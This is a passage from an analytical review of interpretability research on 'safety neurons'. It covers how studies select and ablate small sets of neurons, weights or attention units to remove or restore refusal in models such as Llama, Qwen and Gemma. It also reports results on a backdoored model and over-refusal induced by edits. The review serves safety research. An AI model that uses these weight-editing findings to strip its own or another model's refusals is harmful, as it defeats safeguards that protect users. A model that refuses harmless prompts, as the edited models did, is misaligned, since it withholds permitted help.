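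Using a complete reply as the target also ties the score to one wording. A neuron that makes "I'm unable to assist" more likely may make "I can't help with that" less likely, and if only the second sentence is the target, the neuron will appear to suppress refusal. Using the model's own refusals, as Wei and colleagues did, should reduce this error, since the model is already likely to produce those wordings.

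*NeuronTune* (Pan, Xu and colleagues, 2025) applies integrated gradients to the probability of a whole safe reply when the prompt contains an attack. It computes a parallel score on harmless questions to find neurons that support usefulness. The attack makes the safety target more demanding, because each neuron is scored on how much it supports refusal on prompts designed to prevent refusal.

Yu, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *SafeSeek*, move further from plain scoring. They attach a mask to every unit, multiply the unit's output by it, and learn all the masks together by gradient descent. Their "neuron" is any single output of a weight matrix, in attention or in an MLP, which makes it closer to a neuron row than to a hidden unit. In the main safety experiment they use such neurons in the MLPs, and whole attention heads (the parallel parts of an attention block) elsewhere. The general objective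 is to minimise

$$D_{\text{KL}}(\text{full model}\,\|\,\text{masked model}) + \lambda \sum_u m_u$$

The first term measures how far the masked model's predictions are from the full model's. The second adds up the masks, so the loss falls when units are switched off. Here $\lambda$ sets the balance between the two and is unrelated to Eswar and colleagues' language penalty.

Each mask has to end as 0 or 1, but a jump between those values has no useful gradient. Yu and colleagues therefore use the binary value when they run the model forwards, and treat it as a smooth number when they compute the gradient, a trick called the straight-through estimator. They tested it on a model into which they had trained a backdoor, a hidden trigger. The model scored 72 per cent on a mathematics test after they removed the units found with the trick, but zero after they removed the units found without it.

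For safety, one method learns two masks at once. One marks a small circuit that should refuse harmful requests by itself. The other marks the large remainder of the model, which should keep its general abilities but no longer refuse. The loss penalises overlap between the two masks.

Learning masks jointly can handle redundancy that separate scores miss. Take the earlier example of two groups of neurons that each add 4 to a margin of −3. Gradient × activation would give both groups equal credit. A small circuit that only has to refuse needs just one group, whereas a remainder that must not refuse has to lose both. The two masks can therefore give different answers, and on Llama 3.1 8B they did:

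| Set found in Llama 3.1 8B | Attention heads | Neurons |
|---|---|---|
| Circuit that refuses by itself | 0.32 per cent | 1.38 per cent |
| Units missing from the remainder that no longer refuses | 3.03 per cent | 0.79 per cent |

Yu and colleagues call both sets the safety circuit, although their sizes are too different for them to be the same set. Their stated goal for the small circuit covers only harmful requests. A circuit that refused every request would meet that goal, so the small circuit's refusals alone don't show that it can tell harmful requests from harmless ones.

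### Selecting neurons without gradients

Gradient-free selectors need no backward pass, and most score a component by how active it is or how much it adds. Wei and colleagues also tried one called Wanda, which multiplies the size of each weight by the overall size of the inputs that reach it. This score reflects how much signal passes through a weight, but not how that signal affects the reply.

A contrast between prompts adds some specificity. Herring, Naviasky and Malhotra (2026), in *Targeted Neuron Modulation via Contrastive Pair Search*, record the activation of each MLP neuron at the last token of the prompt, and compute

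$$\delta_j = \text{mean}_{\text{harmful}}(a_j) - \text{mean}_{\text{harmless}}(a_j)$$

They discard neurons that are among the most active on at least 80 per cent of a varied set of prompts, then rank the rest by the absolute value of $\delta_j$. This is roughly attribution patching without the slope. If a neuron's activation averages 3 on harmful prompts and 1 on harmless ones, $\delta_j$ is 2 whether the slope of the margin is 0.6 or zero. A large difference therefore supports only a predictive claim. Herring and colleagues found similar activation differences in base models, before refusal training, and changing those neurons had little effect on refusal.

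Chen and colleagues compare two versions of one model, before and after safety training, instead of two kinds of prompt. They let one version write a reply, run both versions over the same text, and record each MLP neuron's activation at every token of the reply. The neuron's change score is the root mean square of the differences:

$$\sqrt{\text{mean}\left[(a_{\text{before}} - a_{\text{after}})^2\right]}$$

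A neuron can rank high even if its activation moves in different directions on different tokens. For example, if the activation differs between the two versions by 0.3 at one token and by −0.4 at another, the plain average is −0.05, but the change score is about 0.35. The comparison makes sense only if a neuron means the same thing in both versions. To ensure this, Chen and colleagues used a training method that rescales activations and leaves the original weights unchanged. But preference training can alter tone and length as well as safety, and the score includes all these changes.

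*H-Neurons* (2025) looks for neurons associated with hallucination, where a model states something false as fact, by training a probe, which is a simple classifier that takes a model's internal values as input. The probe uses the contribution $x_j$ of every neuron to estimate the probability of a hallucination as $\sigma(\sum_j \theta_j x_j)$, where $\sigma$ turns any number into a probability. A penalty on the sum of the absolute weights $|\theta_j|$ pushes most of them to zero, and the few nonzero weights indicate which neurons are associated with hallucination. The training data also includes tokens from outside the answer, to help exclude neurons that only support syntax or general writing.

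The same penalty makes the choice of neurons somewhat arbitrary. When two neurons' activations always rise and fall together, the classifier can use one and give the other a weight of zero. *Hallucination Neurons and Where to Find Them* (2026) repeated the procedure and concluded that it picks representatives from clusters of correlated neurons.

Wei and colleagues trained a separate probe on each of Llama 2's 1,024 attention heads, and more than half of the probes distinguished harmful instructions from harmless ones with over 95 per cent accuracy. Because so many heads carry this information, probe accuracy is a poor way to choose among them.

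Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding and Enhancing Safety Mechanisms of LLMs via Safety-Specific Neuron*, measure how far removing a component would shift the layer's internal representation. Their "neuron" is a row or column of any weight matrix. They keep the components whose removal causes a shift above a threshold on every harmful query in their collection. For an MLP neuron at one token position, the shift is simply the length of the vector that the neuron adds to the residual stream:

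$$\|h_{\text{without } j} - h\| = |a_j| \times \|w_{\text{out},j}\|$$

With an activation of 2.0 and an output vector of length 1.5, the shift is 3.0 whether the vector points towards refusal, away from it, or in an unrelated direction.

This selector makes no comparison with harmless prompts, so a component that the model needs for reading English could meet its criterion on every query. Zhao and colleagues found that the sets for different languages usually overlapped by less than 30 per cent. They take this as evidence that each language has its own safety neurons, but the overlap would also be low if the sets contained many neurons for reading a particular language. One piece of evidence against this second explanation is that the models' general test scores fell only slightly when Zhao and colleagues disabled the English sets. In a later variant, they exclude any safety neuron that is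 also a "foundation neuron", one that the model relies on for general tasks.

*From Detection to Refusal* projects what each MLP neuron adds to the residual stream onto a direction associated with refusal, and selects the neurons with large positive values. This score takes direction into account without computing a gradient, but it covers only a neuron's direct effect, not its effect through later layers.

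### Which labels the selectors need

The labelled data differs more between selectors than their formulas suggest:

| Selector | Unit | Data needed |
|---|---|---|
| Wei and colleagues, set difference | Single weight | Harmful requests with refusals, ordinary requests with answers |
| Miao and colleagues | MLP neuron | The same, in every language studied |
| Eswar and colleagues | Neuron row | Matched harmful and harmless prompts, lists of opening tokens, ordinary text |
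| Yu and colleagues | Attention head and neuron row | Harmful requests, with refusal as the target behaviour |
| Herring and colleagues | MLP neuron | Harmful and harmless prompts |
| Chen and colleagues | MLP neuron | Prompts, and the model before and after safety training |
| *H-Neurons* | Neuron | Replies marked as hallucinated or faithful |
| Zhao and colleagues | Row or column of a matrix | Harmful prompts |

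Chen and colleagues compute their scores without labels, but only because the labels already went into the preference data used to train the second version of the model.

A model may not refuse a prompt labelled harmful, because the label describes only the request. Before any editing, the Llama 3.1 8B model that Eswar and colleagues tested refused 48.8 per cent of the harmful test prompts about hate, but only 2.4 per cent of those about legal matters. On the legal prompts, a contrast between harmful and harmless requests would mostly compare compliance with harmful requests to compliance with harmless ones. This comparison suits a search for rows that support compliance, but a researcher looking for neurons that produce refusal would first need to check which harmful prompts the model refuses.

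## Do small sets of neurons control safety behaviour when they are changed?

Researchers test a ranking of components by changing the top-ranked ones and counting how many harmful requests the model then answers. In several open models, switching off less than 1 per cent of the components raised the share of harmful requests answered from a minority to more than four in five. Most of the studies chose their components without using gradients. Their results support the claim that refusal depends on small parts of a model, but are weaker evidence on whether gradients are a good way to find those parts.

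### Removing weights, and then freezing them

Wei and colleagues ran the main early test in 2024 on two Llama 2 chat models, which are now old. They used their gradient-based subtraction to select individual weights. Setting less than 3 per cent of the weights to zero raised the rate of compliance with 100 harmful test requests from 0 to over 90 per cent.

The 7-billion-parameter model's average accuracy on six standard tests fell from 0.58 but stayed above 0.50. Three of the tests offer two answer choices and three offer four, so guessing would score about 0.375. The model therefore lost at most about two fifths of its advantage over guessing. That loss matters, but it is far smaller than the loss without the subtraction.

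Wei and colleagues counted a reply as compliant if it contained no stock refusal phrase, so an incoherent reply would also count. They compared their method mainly with other ways of choosing components. For example, removing the attention heads that best distinguished harmful from harmless requests produced less compliance than their method did at the same accuracy. They compared against random removal in a different experiment, where they deleted the weights that scored lowest for safety. Accuracy stayed largely stable and resistance to some attacks improved slightly, whereas deleting 10 per cent of the weights at random pushed accuracy below 0.50. The scores evidently separate important weights from unimportant ones, but this experiment doesn't show how deleting 3 per cent at random would affect refusal.

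If a small set of weights carries refusal, freezing it should protect refusal during later training. This matters because fine-tuning on harmless data can weaken a model's refusals by accident. Wei and colleagues froze the weights with the highest safety scores and then fine-tuned the 7-billion-parameter model on ordinary instructions and answers. The table gives the harmful-compliance rate afterwards:

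| Share of weights frozen | 10 training examples | 50 examples | 100 examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 53% | 91% | 94% |
| 9.6% | 52% | 92% | 94% |
| 28.8% | 38% | 91% | 94% |
| 48.1% | 34% | 91% | 94% |
| 67.3% | 23% | 85% | 89% |

Freezing weights helped only when the training was very short and the frozen set was very large. In the removal experiment, the best cut-offs were around 5 per cent, so even the smallest frozen set probably contained most of the weights whose removal had ended refusal. Wei and colleagues suggest that fine-tuning creates new routes around the old safety mechanism. Fine-tuning may also change the signals that reach the frozen weights. Under either explanation, a model can stop refusing even if the weights its refusals depended on have not changed.

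### Copying activations from a safer model

Chen and colleagues tried to add safety instead of removing it. They selected MLP neurons without gradients, by comparing activations before and after safety training in 7-billion-parameter versions of Llama 2, Mistral and Gemma. They then tested the neurons while the model wrote a whole reply:

1. Run the safety-trained model on the text so far and store the selected neurons' activations.
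2. Run the less safe model on the same text, with those activations copied in.
3. Add the token that the less safe model predicts, and repeat.

*Towards Understanding Safety Alignment* patched the 20,000 neurons that had changed most, which is 5.7 per cent of the MLP neurons in Llama 2, 4.4 per cent in Mistral and 2.9 per cent in Gemma. The published 2025 version of the paper reports that patching about 5 per cent of neurons restored over 90 per cent of safety performance.

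The meaning of "90 per cent" depends on the calculation. Chen and colleagues used a separate model to give each reply a cost score, with lower scores for safer replies. Gemma's average on one benchmark, BeaverTails, went from −8.2 to −12.6, and the safety-trained version scored −13.6. The patched score is 93 per cent of the safety-trained one, but the patch closed only 81 per cent of the gap between the two versions. The gap is the better measure, because the model already had some safety before the patch. The 2024 preprint's scores give these figures:

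| Model | Gap closed on BeaverTails | Gap closed on HarmBench |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 102% | 81% |
| Mistral 7B | 97% | 82% |
| Gemma 7B | 81% | 71% |

Chen and colleagues found the neurons using a dataset separate from both benchmarks, so the effect carries over to new prompts, although it is weaker on HarmBench. The patch barely affected the models' ability to predict ordinary text.

Safety training in this experiment only rescaled MLP activations, so copying all of them would have restored the full effect by construction. The experiment shows that copying activations from a small share of the MLP neurons is enough, but it can't show that safety is located in the MLPs rather than in attention.

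Layer-matched random sets of 20,000 neurons had no effect, which is good evidence that the result is specific to the selected neurons. However, the control did not match the size of the disturbance. Only 876 of 341,248 neurons in Llama 2 had a change score above 0.1, so most random neurons must have had nearly the same activation in both versions of the model, and copying them changed very little.

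A further experiment partly makes up for this. Chen and colleagues trained separate models for safety and for helpfulness, and found about 15,000 neurons that were important in both. They copied the shared neurons' activations from one model into the other:

| Model | Helpfulness activations copied into the safety model | Safety activations copied into the helpfulness model |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | Cost +9.7, helpfulness +9.3 | Cost −12.9, helpfulness −3.5 |
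| Mistral 7B | Cost +7.4, helpfulness +7.3 | Cost −11.9, helpfulness −1.1 |
| Gemma 7B | Cost +2.8, helpfulness +2.1 | Cost −8.3, helpfulness −2.9 |

Changing the same neurons made a model safer or less safe depending on which activations were inserted, so the safety improvement was not a general effect of disturbing them. Chen and colleagues use this to explain the "alignment tax", the loss of helpfulness that often accompanies safety training, because safety and helpfulness require different activations from the same neurons. The name "safety neuron" is also misleading, since most of these neurons matter just as much for helpfulness. The neuron rankings for reasoning and information extraction overlapped much less with the safety ranking than the helpfulness ranking did.

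### Switching off rows and columns

Zhao and colleagues reported an even smaller set in 2025. With their gradient-free selector, they chose about 0.5 per cent of the matrix rows and columns in each of three models and switched them off. For comparison, they switched off an equal number chosen at random. These are the average harmful-compliance rates on three sets of requests:

| Model | Unchanged | Random set off | Selected set off |
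|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B Chat | 4.2% | 6.0% | 87.2% |
| Llama 3 8B Instruct | 19.0% | 21.9% | 82.8% |
| Mistral 7B Instruct v0.2 | 36.7% | 38.6% | 86.5% |

Average accuracy on tests of knowledge and mathematics fell by only 1.1 to 3.0 percentage points, so general damage is unlikely to explain the increase in compliance. However, Zhao and colleagues also judged compliance by keywords. As they enlarged the set of neurons, compliance jumped suddenly instead of rising steadily, perhaps because other components can compensate for small losses but not for larger ones.

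In Llama 2, 77 per cent of the selected units were in attention, but this share depends partly on where the threshold falls on two different scales. For an MLP, the selector measures the change in the block's output, while for attention it approximates the change in the attention weights.

Zhang, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Who Transfers Safety?*, examined only attention, where their unit is a row or column of a weight matrix. They worked on two more recent models and seven languages, from English to Nepali. In each layer, they listed the top 3 per cent of units for jailbreak requests and the top 3 per cent for ordinary ones, again without gradients. The lists overlapped by more than 90 per cent, so subtracting one from the other left less than 0.3 per cent of the units. Masking these had the following effect on the average harmful-compliance rate across languages, with GPT-4o as the judge:

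| Model | Unchanged | Random set masked | Selected set masked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 15.60% | 15.38% | 41.46% |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 30.22% | 31.54% | 66.98% |

The paper reports an increase of 25.85 per cent for Qwen3-8B, but this figure is in percentage points. The rate rose to about 2.7 times its original level. Qwen3-8B still withheld help on more than half of the harmful requests, so much of its safety must depend on other parts of the model.

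Zhang and colleagues also masked only the units that a language shares with English, which they argue other languages rely on. In languages other than English, average compliance rose from 18.14 to 27.60 per cent in Qwen3-8B and from 34.33 to 40.67 per cent in Llama 3.1. These increases are much smaller than those from masking the full sets, so they don't support the paper's description of the two effects as comparable, although the comparison is inexact because these averages leave out English. Random masking barely changed the rates, so the shared units do matter, but they seem to account for only part of the effect.

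### One MLP neuron in a thousand

Herring and colleagues ablated the top 0.1 per cent of MLP neurons in their gradient-free ranking, in eight instruction-tuned Llama and Qwen2.5 models with 1 to 72 billion parameters. They then tested the models on 100 harmful requests. The refusal rate fell by more than half in six models. The largest drop was from 87 to 2 per cent, in Qwen2.5 7B, and the smallest was from 90 to 58 per cent, in Qwen2.5 3B. Average accuracy on a broad knowledge test stayed within one point of its original level.

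A judge model's scores for harmful help rose by an average of only 6 per cent for the Llama models and 31 per cent for the Qwen models, while refusals fell by an average of 54 and 67 percentage points respectively. Many replies must have stopped looking like refusals without becoming very harmful. This fits Liu and colleagues' view that such neurons mainly control the wording of a refusal.

Herring and colleagues report no test with random neurons. Their main comparison is with the base version of each model, where they repeated the search and conclude that ablation changes the content of replies but not refusal. Four of the eight pairs show why this is hard to judge:

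| Model | Refusals in the instruction-tuned version | Refusals in the base version |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 43.4% → 20.2% | 2.0% → 0.0% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 72.7% → 12.1% | 12.1% → 3.0% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 82.8% → 13.1% | 20.2% → 16.2% |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 65.7% → 5.1% | 35.4% → 21.2% |

Most base models rarely refused, so there were few refusals to remove. In those that refused more often, refusals sometimes fell considerably, by two fifths in the largest Qwen model and by three quarters in the largest Llama model. The difference between base and tuned models looks real but less clear-cut than the conclusion suggests.

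The unmodified Llama 3.2 1B refuses 90 per cent of the harmful requests in the main results but 43.4 per cent in this comparison. Herring and colleagues attribute the difference to the smaller set of prompts they used to select neurons. But selecting neurons can't change the unmodified model's refusal rate, so the discrepancy remains unexplained.

They also compared the top 200 refusal neurons in two base models with those in the tuned versions. The base and tuned versions shared only 17 of these neurons in Llama 3.2 1B and 28 in Qwen2.5 3B. Most of the neurons in both versions were in the last layers, but so were the neurons for naming capital cities and for subject–verb agreement. We can therefore learn little about refusal from this late position. It may be partly due to the selector, which compares raw activation differences across layers and so favours layers with large activations.

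Yu, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *SafeEvo*, reached a different conclusion about base models. They looked for rows of the MLP matrices that support refusal by training masks with gradient descent instead of computing attribution scores. In three base models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, the selected rows made up 0.74 to 0.80 per cent of the total. Switching them off reduced refusals to below 1 per cent and raised the harmful-compliance rate from 33–48 per cent to about 90 per cent. Switching off random sets of the same size raised it much less.

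This suggests that some of the mechanism for refusal exists before safety training, and that comparing average activations can miss it. But the masks are trained to find rows whose removal ends refusal, so removing those rows should reduce refusal more than removing a random set, even if they have little to do with refusal in normal use. When Yu and colleagues kept the selected MLP rows and switched off all the others, leaving attention intact, the models refused every harmful request in a new dataset, whereas the unmodified models had refused only 16 to 48 per cent. The isolated rows can produce refusal, but they don't reproduce the conditions under which the original model refuses.

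### Do the results hold in recent models?

Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Do VLMs Share Safety Neurons Across Modalities?*, tested ten models that accept both images and text, including Qwen3.5 and Gemma 4. They defined a unit as either one of the two factors in an MLP neuron's activation or one coordinate of an attention block's output. They shortlisted units with simple classifiers, without using gradients. They then replaced each shortlisted unit's activation with its average on safe requests, and kept the unit if this affected refusal significantly more than the same change did in 300 control units, drawn from the same layers in matching proportions.

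The first search missed many units that took over when the strongest ones were silenced. In Qwen2.5-VL-7B, three successive searches found 76, 22 and 7 units, with all previously found units silenced before each new search. The final sets contained between 48 and 130 units, about 0.01 per cent of the candidates. Silencing a set reduced refusals by 9 to 33 percentage points on new requests from the same sources and by 2 to 21 points on requests from a different source. Knowledge scores barely changed in the seven models where Li and colleagues measured them.

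The effect varied much more on direct harmful requests shown with different kinds of images. Refusals fell from 93 to 6 per cent in Qwen3-VL-2B, but by only 8 points in Qwen3.5-9B, which still refused about 90 per cent of the time. The same kind of search found at most nine units per model for harmful images, and their effect largely disappeared on new images. Changing small sets of neurons can therefore still affect safety behaviour in recent models, but the size of the effect depends heavily on the model and the test. A method that works for text may find almost nothing for images.

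*A Single Neuron Is Sufficient to Bypass Safety Alignment* (2026) reports that changing one neuron can be enough to switch off refusal.

### Why the percentages can't be compared

The claimed shares range from nearly 6 per cent down to 0.01 per cent:

| Study | Gradients used? | Unit | Share changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wei and colleagues | Yes | Single weight | Under 3% |
| Chen and colleagues | No | MLP neuron | 2.9–5.7% |
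| Zhao and colleagues | No | Row or column of any matrix | About 0.5% |
| Zhang and colleagues, *Who Transfers Safety?* | No | Row or column in attention | Under 0.3% |
| Herring and colleagues | No | MLP neuron | 0.1% |
| Yu and colleagues, *SafeEvo* | To train masks | Row of an MLP matrix | 0.74–0.80% |
| Li and colleagues, on image-and-text models | No | Factor of an MLP activation, or attention output | About 0.01% |

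The percentages in this table are hard to compare because some count neurons and others count weights. For that reason alone, they shouldn't be read as progress towards ever smaller mechanisms. In the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2, Chen and colleagues' 20,000 neurons have about 246 million weights between them, and Wei and colleagues' 3 per cent of the model's weights is about 200 million, so the two sets contain similar numbers of weights. But Wei and colleagues' weights could be spread across almost every MLP neuron, whereas Chen and colleagues' set leaves out about 94 per cent of the neurons.

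The researchers also chose set sizes in different ways. Chen and colleagues stopped at 20,000 neurons because that was enough to restore most of the safety effect. Herring and colleagues fixed the share at 0.1 per cent, while Li and colleagues kept every unit that passed a statistical test. None of these procedures finds the smallest set that would work.

The studies also have different goals, and ending refusal may take fewer components than producing it, because a process with several steps can fail when any one of them fails. Researchers set different standards for preserving the model's other abilities, so the percentage of components changed means little without a measure of side effects. *Matryoshka attribution* (2026) learns which parts of the difference between a base model and its tuned version are responsible for refusal. In two Llama 3 models, it removed refusal by changing 1 to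 2 per cent of the parameters and preserved other capabilities. Expected Gradients, a close relative of integrated gradients, did not preserve them when given the same objective.

### Which claims do the interventions support?

The evidence that small sets of neurons are necessary for refusal is strong but limited to particular models and prompts. When the neurons were changed, refusal largely disappeared in Zhao and colleagues' three models and in some of Herring and colleagues' eight, but much of it survived in Qwen3-8B and nearly all of it in Qwen3.5-9B. In the freezing experiment, freezing neurons that were necessary for refusal before further training gave little protection against the effects of that training.

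Chen and colleagues provide the clearest evidence that changing selected neurons can be sufficient to make models safer. Patching those neurons' activations improved safety on several benchmarks with little effect on ordinary text. However, the neurons are sufficient only when given the right activations, which come from a safety-trained model running alongside the patched one. Eswar and colleagues need no second model, because they zero gradient-selected rows to make a model refuse requests involving hate and crime.

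In most of the studies, comparisons with random components support the claim that the effect is specific to the selected ones. This evidence is most convincing where the random components come from the same layers. But a top-ranked component usually affects the network more than a random one, whatever the ranking is meant to measure. A stricter control would change other components in the same layers, chosen to disturb the network equally but with no known link to safety. Changing the top-ranked components reduces general ability only slightly, which is indirect evidence that such a control would not end refusal.

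It seems doubtful that only one small set of components controls safety behaviour. In Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, Herring and colleagues reduced refusals from 90 to 34 per cent by ablating MLP neurons alone. Zhang and colleagues more than doubled harmful compliance in the same model by masking attention units alone. The two sets have no component in common, so neither can be the whole mechanism. They could be successive steps in one computation, with attention carrying information about the request to MLP neurons that help turn it into a refusal, or they could belong to partly separate routes to refusal.

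## Do gradient scores pick better neurons than simpler methods?

Most of the experiments that weakened refusal did not use gradients to choose components, so they don't show that gradients are worth computing. Simpler scores also have practical advantages. *Targeted Interpretable Safety Neuron Enhancement for Multilingual Vision-Language Large Models* (2026) argues for multiplying a neuron's activation by the length of its output vector. This score needs no target reply, avoids a potentially noisy backward pass, and can be compared across languages and between text and images. But it measures the same shift that Zhao and colleagues measure for an MLP neuron, and like their score, it ignores whether the neuron pushes towards refusal.

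Comparing scores fairly requires making the same change to the components each one selects and comparing the effects. Eswar and colleagues did this for seven scores, using neuron rows from both attention and MLP matrices. They first tested whether the scores could identify rows that matter for language in general, and then rows that affect refusal.

### Which rows can a model do without?

For the first test, Eswar and colleagues ranked the rows of five base models with 1 to 12 billion parameters, using seven scores. Four use no gradients: random numbers, the average size of a row's weights, a version of Wanda summed over the row, and mean activation, which is the average size of the row's output. The other three are integrated gradients, relevance propagation, and a combined ranking that averages the two. They computed every score that needs data on the same 128 short passages from Wikipedia.

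They then zeroed the rows that each score ranked lowest and, separately, the rows it ranked highest. They measured the damage with perplexity, which is high when a model gives low probabilities to the words that actually come next. A model that gives every correct token a probability of one tenth has a perplexity of 10. With a good score, removing the lowest-ranked rows should do little harm and removing the highest-ranked rows should do a lot. The difference is what they call the validity gap:

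$$\text{gap} = \text{PPL}_{\text{highest removed}} - \text{PPL}_{\text{lowest removed}}$$

The unedited Llama 3.1 8B has a perplexity of 10.6. Removing 30 per cent of its rows gave these results:

| Score | Perplexity, lowest-ranked removed | Perplexity, highest-ranked removed |
|---|---|---|
| Combined ranking | 66.1 | 1.5 million |
| Integrated gradients | 97.8 | 1.4 million |
| Relevance propagation | 830 | 8.3 million |
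| Mean activation | 139,874 | 0.9 million |
| Wanda | 360,083 | 1.0 million |
| Random | 762,286 | 0.6 million |
| Weight size | 1.05 million | 2.0 million |

Llama 3 has a vocabulary of about 128,000 tokens, so a model that gave every token equal probability would have a perplexity of about 128,000. Removing the rows ranked least important by mean activation therefore makes the model predict text worse than a uniform guess. Using gradient-based scores to choose the rows did far less damage in all five models. At 30 per cent removal, perplexity ranged from 66 to 993 with gradient-based scores, while the lowest perplexity with any other score was 48,289.

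The validity gap is a poor summary because the perplexity after removing the highest-ranked rows is so large that it determines almost the whole difference. On Qwen3-8B, the gap is 1.65 billion for weight size, 311 million for mean activation, 37 million for relevance propagation and 27 million for integrated gradients. The simple scores do best by this measure, but all these perplexities come from models that have completely broken down, so the differences between them mean little.

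Mean activation is also much better at finding important rows than unimportant ones. When Eswar and colleagues removed the 5 per cent of rows that each method ranked highest in Llama 3.1 8B, perplexity rose to 715,000 with mean activation, 653,000 with integrated gradients and 611,000 with relevance propagation. Gradients have a large advantage at the bottom of the ranking, but that matters more for pruning than for finding safety neurons, which uses the top.

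Removing 30 per cent of rows damages a model badly, even when the better scores choose them. On eight standard tests, the average accuracy of Llama 3.1 8B fell from 67 per cent to 38 with integrated gradients, 29 with relevance propagation and 32 with random removal. When 10 per cent were removed, accuracy was 58 per cent with integrated gradients but 33 with relevance propagation, close to the 31 for random removal. Relevance propagation did much better on the other four models at 10 per cent removal.

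A further control helps to explain the difference. For each gradient method, Eswar and colleagues removed the same number of rows from every layer but chose the rows within each layer at random:

| Rows removed (30 per cent) | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest by integrated gradients | 98 | 229 |
| Random rows in the same layers | 1,301 | 3,239 |
| Lowest by relevance propagation | 830 | 724 |
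| Random rows in the same layers | 459 | 649 |

Integrated gradients beat its control by a wide margin, so it can identify unimportant rows within a layer. Relevance propagation did slightly worse than its control on both models, which suggests that its advantage here came entirely from choosing the right layers. Eswar and colleagues compare these controls with the combined ranking and conclude that layer choice does not explain the result. This holds for the combined ranking and integrated gradients, but not for relevance propagation.

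The choice of layers may also explain much of the simple scores' failure. The audit ranks all of a model's rows together, and both weight size and Wanda rate rows in late layers as more important, so the audit removes rows in early layers first. Wei and colleagues instead used Wanda to compare weights within one row. Ranking rows within each layer would have been a fairer test of these scores.

The simple scores did better than the gradient methods in one case. On Gemma 3 12B, removing the lowest 10 per cent of rows by Wanda or mean activation left perplexity at 19.0 and accuracy at 69.2 per cent, the same as in the unedited model. Relevance propagation raised perplexity to 36 and integrated gradients raised it to 57. The simple scores may have done better only because the rows they removed first belong to the image encoder, which is not used when the input is text. Gemma 3 12B also accepts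 images, and the audit counts 499 weight matrices in it, more than its text layers contain. At 15 per cent removal, both simple scores were far worse than the gradient methods.

### A repeatable ranking can still be wrong

Researchers often take it as a good sign if a score produces the same ranking from different data. Eswar and colleagues tested this by ranking the rows of Llama 3.1 8B from 8 passages and again from all 128. They compared the two rankings by rank correlation, and by the overlap (Jaccard) between the lowest 30 per cent of rows in each:

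| Score | Rank correlation | Overlap | Perplexity, lowest-ranked removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wanda | 0.9998 | 0.98 | 360,083 |
| Mean activation | 0.994 | 0.93 | 139,874 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.965 | 0.76 | 97.8 |
| Relevance propagation | 0.913 | 0.64 | 830 |

The most repeatable rankings did the most damage, including on Qwen3-8B. Wanda and mean activation are repeatable because they depend mainly on properties of the model that hardly change from one passage to another. Repeatability doesn't make a ranking a measure of importance, since a ranking by weight size would be perfectly repeatable simply because it uses no text.

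Integrated gradients is both more stable and less damaging than relevance propagation on these two models, so a less stable ranking is not always better. A ranking can also change considerably and still be useful. When Eswar and colleagues calculated integrated gradients from web pages instead of Wikipedia, the overlap between the two lists of unimportant rows was 0.77. Perplexity after removal more than doubled, from 98 to 206, but was still hundreds of times lower than with mean activation.

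### Making a model refuse more often

The second test is closer to the question of safety neurons. Eswar and colleagues took instruction-tuned versions of four of the models and zeroed the rows that their contrastive ranking had picked out as supporting compliance. For each of five topics, a separate classifier then labelled the replies to 500 new harmful prompts and 500 matched harmless ones. These are the percentages of harmful prompts that the edited Llama 3.1 8B refused:

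| Topic | Relevance propagation | Integrated gradients | Combined ranking | Mean activation | Random |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hate | 82 | 84 | 85 | 12 | 38 |
| Crime | 91 | 84 | 95 | 8 | 30 |
| Adult content | 49 | 54 | 53 | 1 | 5 |
| Medical | 74 | 58 | 80 | 3 | 12 |
| Legal | 48 | 54 | 38 | 4 | 7 |

The gradient-based edits raised refusal on every topic, while the edits based on mean activation reduced refusal of hate prompts from 49 to 12 per cent. Eswar and colleagues suggest that the most active rows include some that the model needs in order to refuse.

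Mean activation was also unlikely to do well in this test, because it ignores whether a row raises or lowers the margin. The test shows that this direction matters, but a score can account for direction without a backward pass, and the audit includes no such score.

To check whether the exact rows mattered, Eswar and colleagues used layer-matched random controls, with three random sets for each topic:

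| Topic | Share of rows zeroed | Refusal, chosen rows | Refusal, random rows in the same layers | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hate | 2% | 0.81 | 0.27 | 0.54 |
| Crime | 2% | 0.93 | 0.26 | 0.66 |
| Adult content | 1% | 0.50 | 0.04 | 0.46 |
| Medical | 10% | 0.77 | 0.003 | 0.77 |
| Legal | 10% | 0.56 | 0.005 | 0.56 |

This is good evidence that the effect is specific to the chosen rows, at least for relevance propagation on Llama 3.1 8B, the only combination with this control. The results for hate, crime and adult content are the most convincing. The comparison is less informative for medical and legal prompts, because zeroing a random tenth of the rows damages the model so badly that it is unlikely to write anything a classifier would recognise as a refusal. In the first test, it raised the base version's perplexity from 10.6 to over 20,000.

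The refusal rates are probably a little too high, because Eswar and colleagues seem to have picked the best of 36 combinations of set size and language penalty by counting refusals on the same test prompts they used for the reported results. They found that similar combinations usually came within 10 to 20 percentage points of the best one, so this selection can't explain differences of 46 points or more.

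### What the extra refusals cost

The edited Llama 3.1 8B refused at most 8 per cent of the harmless prompts that matched the hate and crime requests, but those prompts don't sound dangerous. On OR-Bench-Hard, a set of 1,000 harmless prompts that look harmful, over-refusal rose from 30 per cent to between 57 and 88 per cent, depending on the topic and the method. Qwen3-8B refused 99 or 100 per cent of these prompts after the relevance-propagation edits for hate, crime and adult content, up from 60 per cent, so those edits did not make it better at recognising danger.

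The edits also damaged mathematical ability. The unedited Llama 3.1 8B solved 51 per cent of the problems in GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems. After the gradient-based edits for hate and crime, it solved between 17 and 29 per cent. Perplexity, a measure of how poorly the model predicts ordinary text, had risen by only 2 to 4 points, so Eswar and colleagues would have missed most of this damage if they had checked only perplexity. After their random edits for the same topics, the model solved at most 8 per cent of the problems.

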